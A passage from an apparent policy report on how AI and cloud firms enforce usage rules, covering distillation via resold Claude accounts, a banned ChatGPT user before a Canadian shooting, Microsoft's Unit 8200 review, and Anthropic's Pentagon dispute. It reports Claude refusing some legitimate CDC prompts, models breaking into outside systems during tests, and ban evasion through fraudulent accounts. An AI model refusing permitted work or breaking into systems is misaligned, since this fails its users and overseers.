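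Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records no disclosure on either question. Meta has long published such figures for its social networks, and the Index cites one of those reports as an example of what inspired its questions. Meta has less to count for its Llama models because people can run them on their own computers. It could have said so, and stating that it doesn't enforce the policy would have earned both points.

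Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote their own reports for the Index (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The researchers compiled the other six reports, including Anthropic's, from public sources. Microsoft and Apple declined to take part, and Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, did not reply. These three companies have no scores as a result, but they may still publish information.

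The results also don't show whether developers have become more open since 2023, when three of ten disclosed how they enforced their policies. The Index now covers different companies, and most of its questions have changed. For example, none of them now cover whether developers give users reasons for enforcement decisions or let them appeal.

### Threat reports

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports, which describe specific cases of misuse. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's February 2026 report. OpenAI had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's first female prime minister. Some users had posed as a dating agency, law firms or American officials.

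Such cases can show misuse that is hard to recognize from one conversation. The people behind several of the accounts OpenAI described used ChatGPT alongside social media accounts and other tools. A request to polish a friendly message to a stranger breaks no rule, and an investigator may recognize the scam only after finding the fake dating agency that sends the message.

Threat reports cover only the cases that a company caught and chose to publish. If OpenAI's next report described twice as many cases, there might have been more misuse, OpenAI might have become better at finding it, or its staff might have written up more of what they found. Companies also have reason to favour striking cases, such as foreign influence campaigns, over routine ones. So if a report includes no cases of nudify tools or academic cheating, that doesn't show that such misuse is rare or that the company ignores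 it.

The Index did not give OpenAI the point for how it handles reports of misuse. To earn that point, a company must explain how people can report misuse, how quickly it will respond, and when it discloses the results. Knowing how OpenAI chose its cases would give readers a better idea of what it left out.

### The missing numbers

The most important omissions are prevalence (how many accounts break the rules) and detection rate (the share of those accounts that the company catches). If 95% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in early 2026 were correct, it caught about 10.8 million accounts that had broken its rules. Anthropic would have published the same total whether those were 90% of 12 million violating accounts or 11% of 100 million.

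The ban counts also don't show how long companies took to act. An account that Anthropic banned within a minute counts the same as one it banned after a year of running a scam. The EU reports include some response times, but measure them only from when a complaint was made.

A breakdown by rule should be the easiest of these figures to supply, because a company normally has to decide which rule an account broke before banning it. Anthropic already divides its child safety reports by type, and Google does the same for the pages that carry its ads. Half-yearly totals for broad categories would let the public see whether a million bans were for fraud or for signing up from the wrong country. A company might worry that detailed figures would show offenders which rules it enforces least, but totals this broad would reveal very little.

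## Four enforcement cases at AI and cloud companies

For a few cases, company statements, court papers and news reports describe what a company knew about the customer and what happened after the ban, which a count of banned accounts leaves out. The four cases below test different steps of enforcement: identifying the customer, following up a ban, detecting a violation, and keeping a rule when the customer is more powerful than the supplier.

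Each of these cases became public because people died, journalists investigated or the parties argued publicly, so the cases can show how a step fails but not how often. OpenAI may have banned thousands of people who wrote violent messages but never hurt anyone, and no newspaper would report those bans.

### Resold access to Claude

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic's terms also forbid customers from training other models on Claude's outputs without permission.

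Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of violating the company's regional restrictions and terms. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and trained their own models on the results. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

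| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, operating a computer | The same kind of data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
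| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

According to Anthropic, the developers got access to Claude through resellers. These businesses open large numbers of accounts with Anthropic and with cloud companies that offer Claude, then sell the access. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it.

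Anthropic could see a lot about these accounts without knowing who ran them. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a per-account limit would not have caught them. Individual requests also looked harmless, such as Anthropic's example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such prompts became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts. Some of the accounts also shared payment methods or sent their requests in sync.

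The weak point was therefore the check on new customers. Anthropic says that resellers most often exploited the sign-up routes for students and teachers, security researchers and startups, and that it has since tightened verification for all of these. It has also built tools to detect coordinated accounts, and it shares technical warning signs with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing these signs could help because a reseller that loses its accounts with Anthropic may still reach Claude through a cloud host.

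Anthropic does not say when the copying began or when it banned the accounts, so outsiders can't calculate its time to action. It does say that it detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, so the accounts were evidently still working. Anthropic may not have noticed them yet, or it may have let them run to learn more.

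Almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accused. Anthropic also used the announcement to argue for restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. It described the kinds of evidence it had and said industry partners had confirmed some of it, but did not publish the underlying data. Fortune (2026) treated the claims as allegations and raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. None of the three developers had responded when TechInformed published its report.

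The breach of the regional rule is easier to establish, because if the accounts did belong to these companies, the companies broke that rule whatever they did with the answers. To show that the companies trained models on the answers, Anthropic had to infer their purpose from the pattern of requests. Its announcement mentions no lawsuit, which fits Henderson and Lemley's view that clauses against competitors are the hardest to enforce in court.

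### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to DW. She then shot dead five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

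OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). After an automated system flagged the account, OpenAI's staff decided that the user had broken the usage policy and closed her account. They also considered telling the police, but did not because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated the matter, according to Fortune (2026).

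OpenAI had therefore found the violation, reviewed it and banned the user, which is all a usage policy normally provides for. But a ban protects the service better than the public, because the person is still free to act and the company can no longer see what they write.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, because OpenAI's system for recognizing banned users who return missed a second account she had used. The company discovered this account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary doesn't say when the user opened it or what she used it for, so readers can't tell whether it contained another warning.

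OpenAI set a high bar for referring users to the police. A spokesperson said that overly broad referrals could cause distress and other unintended harm, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack*. People write violent fiction, seek help with violent thoughts, and make threats they don't mean, and a visit from armed officers could endanger some of them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI bans 10,000 people a year for violent messages, and ten of them are planning an attack. If it reported everyone, it would report all ten, but only 0.1% of its reports would concern people planning an attack. If a stricter threshold cut the reports to 200, including four of the ten, that share would rise to 2%, but OpenAI would miss the other six. The true numbers are not public, so one terrible case can't show whether the threshold was too high overall.

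The test had a flaw, because someone planning violence has no need to tell a chatbot the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss all three with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and OpenAI says that under its new criteria it would refer the account banned in June.

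OpenAI made that judgment after the attack, when the right answer was obvious. But O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the changes came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have used them to review people it had recently banned. The letter does not mention such a review, which would have taken far less work than searching every account.

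Nobody can tell from the public record whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. O'Leary's letter does not describe the messages, and the police might have had too little evidence to act. The police confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack. By then, eight months had passed since the ban.

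In the letter, sent on February 26, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use. It also promised transparency about its reports to the police, but did not say what figures it would publish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Eby had already called for a national threshold for reporting, which would mean that companies no longer made the whole decision themselves.

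### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of its services twice in 2025 and reached different conclusions. The first review followed complaints from employees and the public that the military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service and AI tools to target people in Gaza. On May 15, Microsoft (2025) announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents, and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

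Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it could not see the work the ministry ran on other companies' clouds.

On August 6, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call made the much more specific allegation that the Israeli military had intercepted millions of Palestinians' phone calls, stored them on Azure and used them to choose bombing targets in Gaza, according to Capital Brief's *Microsoft disables Israel defence ministry services after evidence of Gaza surveillance*. Nine days later, Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The company said its standard terms prohibited using Azure to store data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

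On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but it continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft acted 50 days after the Guardian's story and 133 days after reporting that it had found no violation.

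Microsoft says it never opened the ministry's files, because it promises customers privacy. The investigators relied on Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents, emails and messages, so the company already had, or could get, at least some of the evidence before the Guardian published anything. Confidentiality limited what Microsoft could prove, but it doesn't fully explain why the first review found nothing.

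A better explanation may be that the first review had less information. Renting a lot of storage in the Netherlands breaks no rule, so an investigator could see the bill and suspect nothing without a report that a particular unit was storing intercepted calls there. Smith credited the Guardian with having sources outside Microsoft whose information the company could not obtain itself. A host could look for misuse before it becomes a scandal by asking its largest government customers in sensitive fields what they store and comparing their answers with its sales and usage records.

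Microsoft's response is also consistent with worry about its reputation, because the precise allegation and the bad publicity came in the same article.

The withdrawal seems to have done little to stop the surveillance. The unit, known as Unit 8200, appears to have moved the data out of the country within days of the Guardian's story, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to reporting relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions about this. Lawfare reports that Israeli officials said the unit had backed up the data before losing access and that its operations were not damaged. The officials had an obvious interest in playing down the loss, but their account fits the reported move.

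The published allegation warned the customer and Microsoft at the same time, and the customer acted faster. If Microsoft had suspended the storage before investigating, it would have cut off a government ministry largely on the word of unnamed sources, and a mistake could have disrupted services unrelated to surveillance. Microsoft instead disabled only some subscriptions, which let it act on the violation without dropping the customer entirely, but outsiders can't check whether it disabled the right ones.

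### Anthropic's two limits on military use

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether Anthropic could keep two restrictions in its usage policy. Nobody accused the Pentagon of breaking the policy.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. The usage policy for Claude Gov was looser than the public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

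Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon complied with its usage policy. It could not see the military's prompts. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores either, and the monitor could not block anything. Lin describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit".

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

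At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also mentioned the alternative of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3.

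A supplier can usually put pressure on a customer by threatening to stop serving it, but that threat is weak when the customer has other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many others who had never raised such concerns. Unlike an ordinary customer, the Pentagon could also damage Anthropic's business with others. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures, if reinstated, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Keeping the two restrictions could therefore have cost Anthropic at least ten times the value of that agreement.

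### The government's argument

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for the two purposes Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. On this view, the dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI. Congress and the courts set limits on the military, and voters can remove a president whose orders they dislike, but none of them has similar control over Anthropic's terms of service.

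The Pentagon also had a practical worry about depending on a supplier that disapproved of some of its work. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. That requirement would make urgent operations hard to plan. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said this raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

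A developer also influences a model through training, which can make the model refuse a request that the contract allows, as Klyman's distinction between usage policies and model behavior policies implies. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Still, a developer's caution can obstruct legitimate government work without any bad intent.

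At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company is free to criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

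These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic accepted it could do, but weaker reasons for treating the company as a security threat. Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are opaque. It then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. That concern fits poorly with an email Michael sent Amodei about a new contract on March 4, the day after the designation, in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here."

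### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | That "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | That "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
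| First ruling, spring 2026 | Blocked the government's measures for the time being | Left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Axios expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She found that the official justification was a four-page memorandum dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions, and she found no evidence that the Pentagon had considered milder measures. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors.

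Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court majority that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also took seriously the possibility that an overly restricted model could shut down in the middle of a military operation.

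The majority answered the objection that the Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude by saying that contractors also build Claude into what they supply, and that examining every such use would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. This is a reasonable argument for a broad exclusion from military systems, but it would not justify barring a contractor from using Claude for unrelated civilian work, which Hegseth's February order did.

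Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so it should cover only deliberate and deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The government had similarly told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, while the appeals court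 found that it acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term.

Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending as of November 20, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

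If the ruling stands, a supplier that openly refuses to drop a restriction can be excluded from military work as a security risk. Companies that want such work will have a reason to accept "all lawful uses" from the start, even if they would prefer some limits. The precedent matters much less when the customer is a private company, such as a nudify app or a toymaker, because private companies cannot designate a supplier a threat to national security.

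### Comparing the cases

| | Resold Claude access | Tumbler Ridge account | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | No access for China or Chinese-owned companies; no unauthorized training on outputs | No violent activities; an internal threshold for telling the police | No mass surveillance of civilians | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans |
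| What the company could see | Requests, payments and network data, but not the real customer | The flagged account, but not the second one in time | Its own business records; it did not open the files | None of the military's prompts |
| Who found the violation | Anthropic, with some help from partners | OpenAI | The Guardian and its partners | Nobody alleged one |
| Time to action | Not disclosed | Ban: not disclosed; police told eight months later, after the attack | 50 days from the Guardian's story | Not applicable |
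| What changed | Stricter sign-up checks, better detection, shared warning signs | Broader criteria for telling the police, promises of better detection | Microsoft disabled some services; the unit reportedly moved its data | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which kept its rule |

More monitoring would have helped in only some of these cases. Anthropic needed to compare accounts, and Microsoft needed a reason to look at its records in a new way. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff had already reviewed the account, so better detection would not have changed their first decision about whether to contact the police, though it might have given them another chance to decide. In the Pentagon dispute, even perfect monitoring would not have strengthened Anthropic's position, because the Pentagon wanted the rule removed and could punish the company for keeping it.

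The evidence in the four cases also varies in reliability. Lin's findings rest on documents and sworn statements that both sides had a chance to challenge. The evidence about the copying Anthropic reported, OpenAI's review and Microsoft's records comes mainly from the companies themselves, which had reason to present their own conduct favourably. OpenAI's admissions that it would now refer the user's account and that it had missed a second one are more credible because they are embarrassing.

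## Laws that turn a company's stated rule into a duty

A usage policy rarely obliges a supplier to act, least of all towards victims who have no contract with it. Some laws now require companies to follow their published rules, while others impose duties regardless of what a company has promised.

### Immunity and notice

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of material that someone else provided. It also protects a service that removes material in good faith. A website can therefore enforce its rules strictly, unevenly or not at all, and in most cases neither a victim nor a banned user can win damages. Copyright is an exception, since a host that ignores a valid infringement notice can lose its protection.

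Section 230 immunity fits a web host or an app store better than the developer of an image model, because the developer's own product makes a nude picture from the user's photo and request. The law remains unsettled on how far the immunity covers AI outputs.

In Europe, a host that learns of illegal material must act quickly or lose its immunity, which is why Javadi and colleagues feared that cloud providers would "play dumb". The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since reduced that risk, because a company no longer loses its protection merely by investigating in good faith. It can still lose that protection if it ignores what it finds, so a manager who expects bad news has some reason not to look. Notice rules cover only illegal material and do not apply to uses that are lawful but against a supplier's policy, such as most academic cheating.

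### The EU's duty to apply terms diligently

Article 14 of the DSA requires a provider to set out in its terms any restrictions it places on "information provided by the recipients of the service" (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter III*). The provider must then apply those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate" way (Eduverse, *Due-diligence duties for all intermediaries and hosting services*). Under Article 17, a host that removes users' material or suspends their accounts must tell them why, which rule they broke and how they can appeal.

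A company can breach the duty by ignoring obvious violations, which isn't diligent, or by banning people on slight suspicion, which isn't proportionate. *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* concludes that Article 14 could in principle let users rely on rights such as free expression against a platform, provided courts and regulators interpret it in line with human rights standards. Article 14 sets no detection rate, so a regulator would have to decide how many violations a diligent company may miss.

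National regulators enforce most of the act, and the European Commission supervises the largest services. The act imposes basic duties on every intermediary and further duties on hosts and larger services (European Commission, 2025). The act doesn't cover some layers of the AI supply chain.

| Layer | Position under the act |
|---|---|
| Domain registrars and delivery networks | Must apply their terms diligently |
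| Cloud hosts and model-sharing sites | Must also give reasons |
| App stores and social networks | Further duties on complaints and repeat offenders; the largest must also assess risks and pay for audits |
| ChatGPT's search function | Under the strictest rules since the Commission designated it in August 2026 |
| A model that a developer sells to other businesses | Unclear |
| Payment companies | Outside the act |

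The wording of Article 14 also limits its reach. A photo that a user uploads is information the user provided, but the picture a model makes from it is less clearly so. A ban on an activity, such as using a model to operate heavy machinery, fits that wording even less well.

In April 2026, after the scandal over Grok's sexualized images, Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) pointed out that the Commission might be able to act against X but not necessarily against Grok. On August 31, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which brings stricter duties. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function are only part of its audience. The stricter duties would therefore apply when a user asks ChatGPT to find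 a nudify site, but perhaps not when a user asks it to edit a photo. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), so it is too early to expect independent audit results.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that Apple's and Google's app store risk assessments under the act describe detection systems and developer requirements that should keep nudify apps away from users. It recommends that Britain learn from this approach. But it also found that the ten most-used nudify tools in its study were available in the EU despite the act.

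### Broken promises as deception

American consumer law also applies to published rules. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and many states have similar laws. If a company tells customers that it enforces a rule and knows that it doesn't, that claim can be illegal even where Section 230 protects the company from liability for the content.

The clearest example is a 2025 case against Aylo, which owns Pornhub. Aylo claimed it "strictly prohibited" child sexual abuse material and sexual material published without consent. The FTC and the state of Utah accused it of doing little to stop either. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) describes how Aylo allegedly failed to do several of the things it promised.

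| What Aylo told the public | What the regulators alleged |
|---|---|
| It promptly reviewed videos that users flagged | It reviewed a video only after more than 15 flags |
| It banned people who uploaded child abuse material | They could return with a new username and email address |
| Digital fingerprinting stopped removed material from returning | For four years the technology did not work effectively, and hundreds of videos came back |
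| Moderators checked everything before publication | Moderators had never reviewed hundreds of thousands of videos on Pornhub |

The flagging rule left a backlog of more than 700,000 videos on Pornhub alone. When Aylo eventually reviewed 70,000 of them, it found that 30% were child sexual abuse material. An outsider who flagged one video would have learned only that it stayed online. The regulators could find the 15-flag threshold because they had access to the company's internal records, and no tester or supplier trace can provide that access.

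Aylo settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement set a $15 million penalty, of which Aylo had to pay $5 million to Utah. Aylo must now verify that everyone in its videos is a consenting adult and let anyone report abuse, not just the people depicted. An independent auditor will check compliance every two years for ten years, according to the Utah Attorney General. Techdirt's *The FTC’s Settlement With Aylo* reports that a federal court has approved the order.

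Aylo made its biggest change well before the case. In 2020, it removed more than 10.5 million videos after Visa and Mastercard threatened to fine it or cut it off. But such pressure may not last. By Ferguson's account, Aylo suspended some channels to avoid card-network fines, then restored most of them when the threat had passed. A permanent order with regular audits would be much harder to wait out.

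Compulsory checks could also endanger criminal prosecutions. Riana Pfefferkorn argues in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) that the order creates this risk. American courts usually accept evidence from a company's voluntary search. If the government orders the search, a defendant can argue that the company acted as its agent and needed a warrant. A regulator could reduce this risk by penalizing false claims about searches without requiring the searches themselves, but a company could then stop searching as long as it also stopped claiming to search.

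In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, as Fortune (2026) reported. The jury counted 75,000 violations, and the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each brought the total to $375 million. Meta said it would appeal.

The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains how the state avoided Section 230 by suing over Meta's own statements and product design rather than what users posted. In a second phase, the judge rejected Meta's claim of immunity, ordered it to pay another $567 million for mental health programmes, and imposed five years of supervised changes. The case shows that the penalty for safety claims can be large enough to matter even to Meta. But it was mainly about child safety on social networks, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat an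 AI company's usage policy.

### Inquiries into AI companies

In October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency asked about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) confirms that the inquiry began in the summer. The main trigger was a series of incidents in which models broke into outside systems during tests, rather than misuse by customers. But because the FTC requested both marketing materials and records of safeguards, it can compare the companies' claims with their practice, as it did with Aylo.

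Eight states sued OpenAI that same week under their own consumer protection laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI answered that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a halt to tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

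These suits may be harder to win than the Aylo case would have been, because whether a chatbot is "safe" is partly a matter of opinion, while whether a company reviews flagged videos promptly is a matter of fact. OpenAI made a more specific claim after the teddy bear scandal when it said that it monitors and enforces its rules for every developer. A regulator with access to OpenAI's records could check how often the company had acted against a developer without being prompted by outsiders.

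### The 48-hour removal duty

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, applies regardless of what a company has promised. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted or their representative.

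FTC (2026) announced a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply and wrote to 15 large companies, including Apple, Amazon, Meta and X. Platforms face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Because there is a deadline, anyone who knows when a victim made a request can check whether the platform was late. Most usage policies don't give auditors a test like this.

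The act works best for images that circulate publicly. It covers websites, apps and other services that provide a forum for users' content, along with services that regularly publish or make available nonconsensual intimate images. That definition is much harder to apply to card networks or to web hosts that only rent out servers. The removal duty also doesn't help with a fake nude that a classmate keeps on his phone.

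The FTC has nevertheless tried to use the act against the tools. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the agency sent warning letters to 12 nudify sites, telling them to "immediately come into compliance". In its template letter, the agency wrote that staff had "reason to believe" each site was a covered platform. A site that shows customers' creations in a public gallery probably qualifies, but one that sends each picture only to the customer who ordered it could dispute that it does. Even if all 12 complied with the removal rule, they could keep making new images.

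### Banning the tools themselves

Britain has gone further by making it a crime to supply nudify tools. Its rules come from three acts, which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue summarizes.

| Act | What it does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Criminalizes sharing intimate images without consent; makes social networks and search engines assess risks and remove illegal material | App stores do not have the same duties |
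| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Since February 6, 2026, criminalizes creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | Applies to the person who makes or requests the image, not the tool's suppliers |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Criminalizes supplying nudify tools; sets a 48-hour deadline for removing reported images | Many operators are outside Britain |

The Online Safety Act, enforced by the regulator Ofcom, places a duty similar to the EU's on the largest services. If their terms state that they will remove a kind of content, they must run systems designed to do so. The extra duties depend on Ofcom deciding which services qualify, which it had postponed until July 2026. Ofcom has also advised companies to search for abusive images proactively, but the advice isn't binding.

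When the institute checked on April 1, 2026, 163 of the 181 nudify sites it studied appeared accessible from Britain, and only two of those verified that users were adults. The Crime and Policing Act became law four weeks later, so this count is a useful baseline. If most of the sites are still accessible a year after the new offence takes effect, the ban has probably had little effect on foreign operators. If the sites block British visitors, researchers will need to check whether customers get around this.

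A ban on tools also has to distinguish nudify apps from ordinary photo editors that someone can misuse. Minnesota passed such a ban, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026) is scathing about nudify apps and Grok but still calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". Lawmakers could reduce the problem by targeting tools that advertise undressing and requiring nudity filters in general editors, though the face-swap study showed that such filters can fail for some people.

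### Disclosure and voluntary commitments

For usage policies, the EU's AI Act mainly requires disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models must give their policies to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on their models, as William Fry's *The Role of Acceptable Use Policies in AI* explains. The accompanying voluntary code of practice includes a form on which developers link to their policy or state that they have none. Developers who sign the code also agree to prohibit copyright infringement in their policy, but none of these steps requires them to ban users.

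Sharing the policy still has some value, because a business customer can't claim ignorance of a rule the developer sent it, and regulators get a dated copy to compare with later conduct. But many developers of open models are exempt from the disclosure duty, even though their customers are the most likely to have missed the rules.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have until December 31, 2026 to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams under a voluntary accord with the White House, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The announced commitments do not include usage policies, but auditors might still examine their enforcement if the minimum standards for internal controls, due by January 31, 2027, require it. The accord leaves out much of the supply chain, including Apple, Cloudflare and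 the card networks.

### Whether companies will promise less

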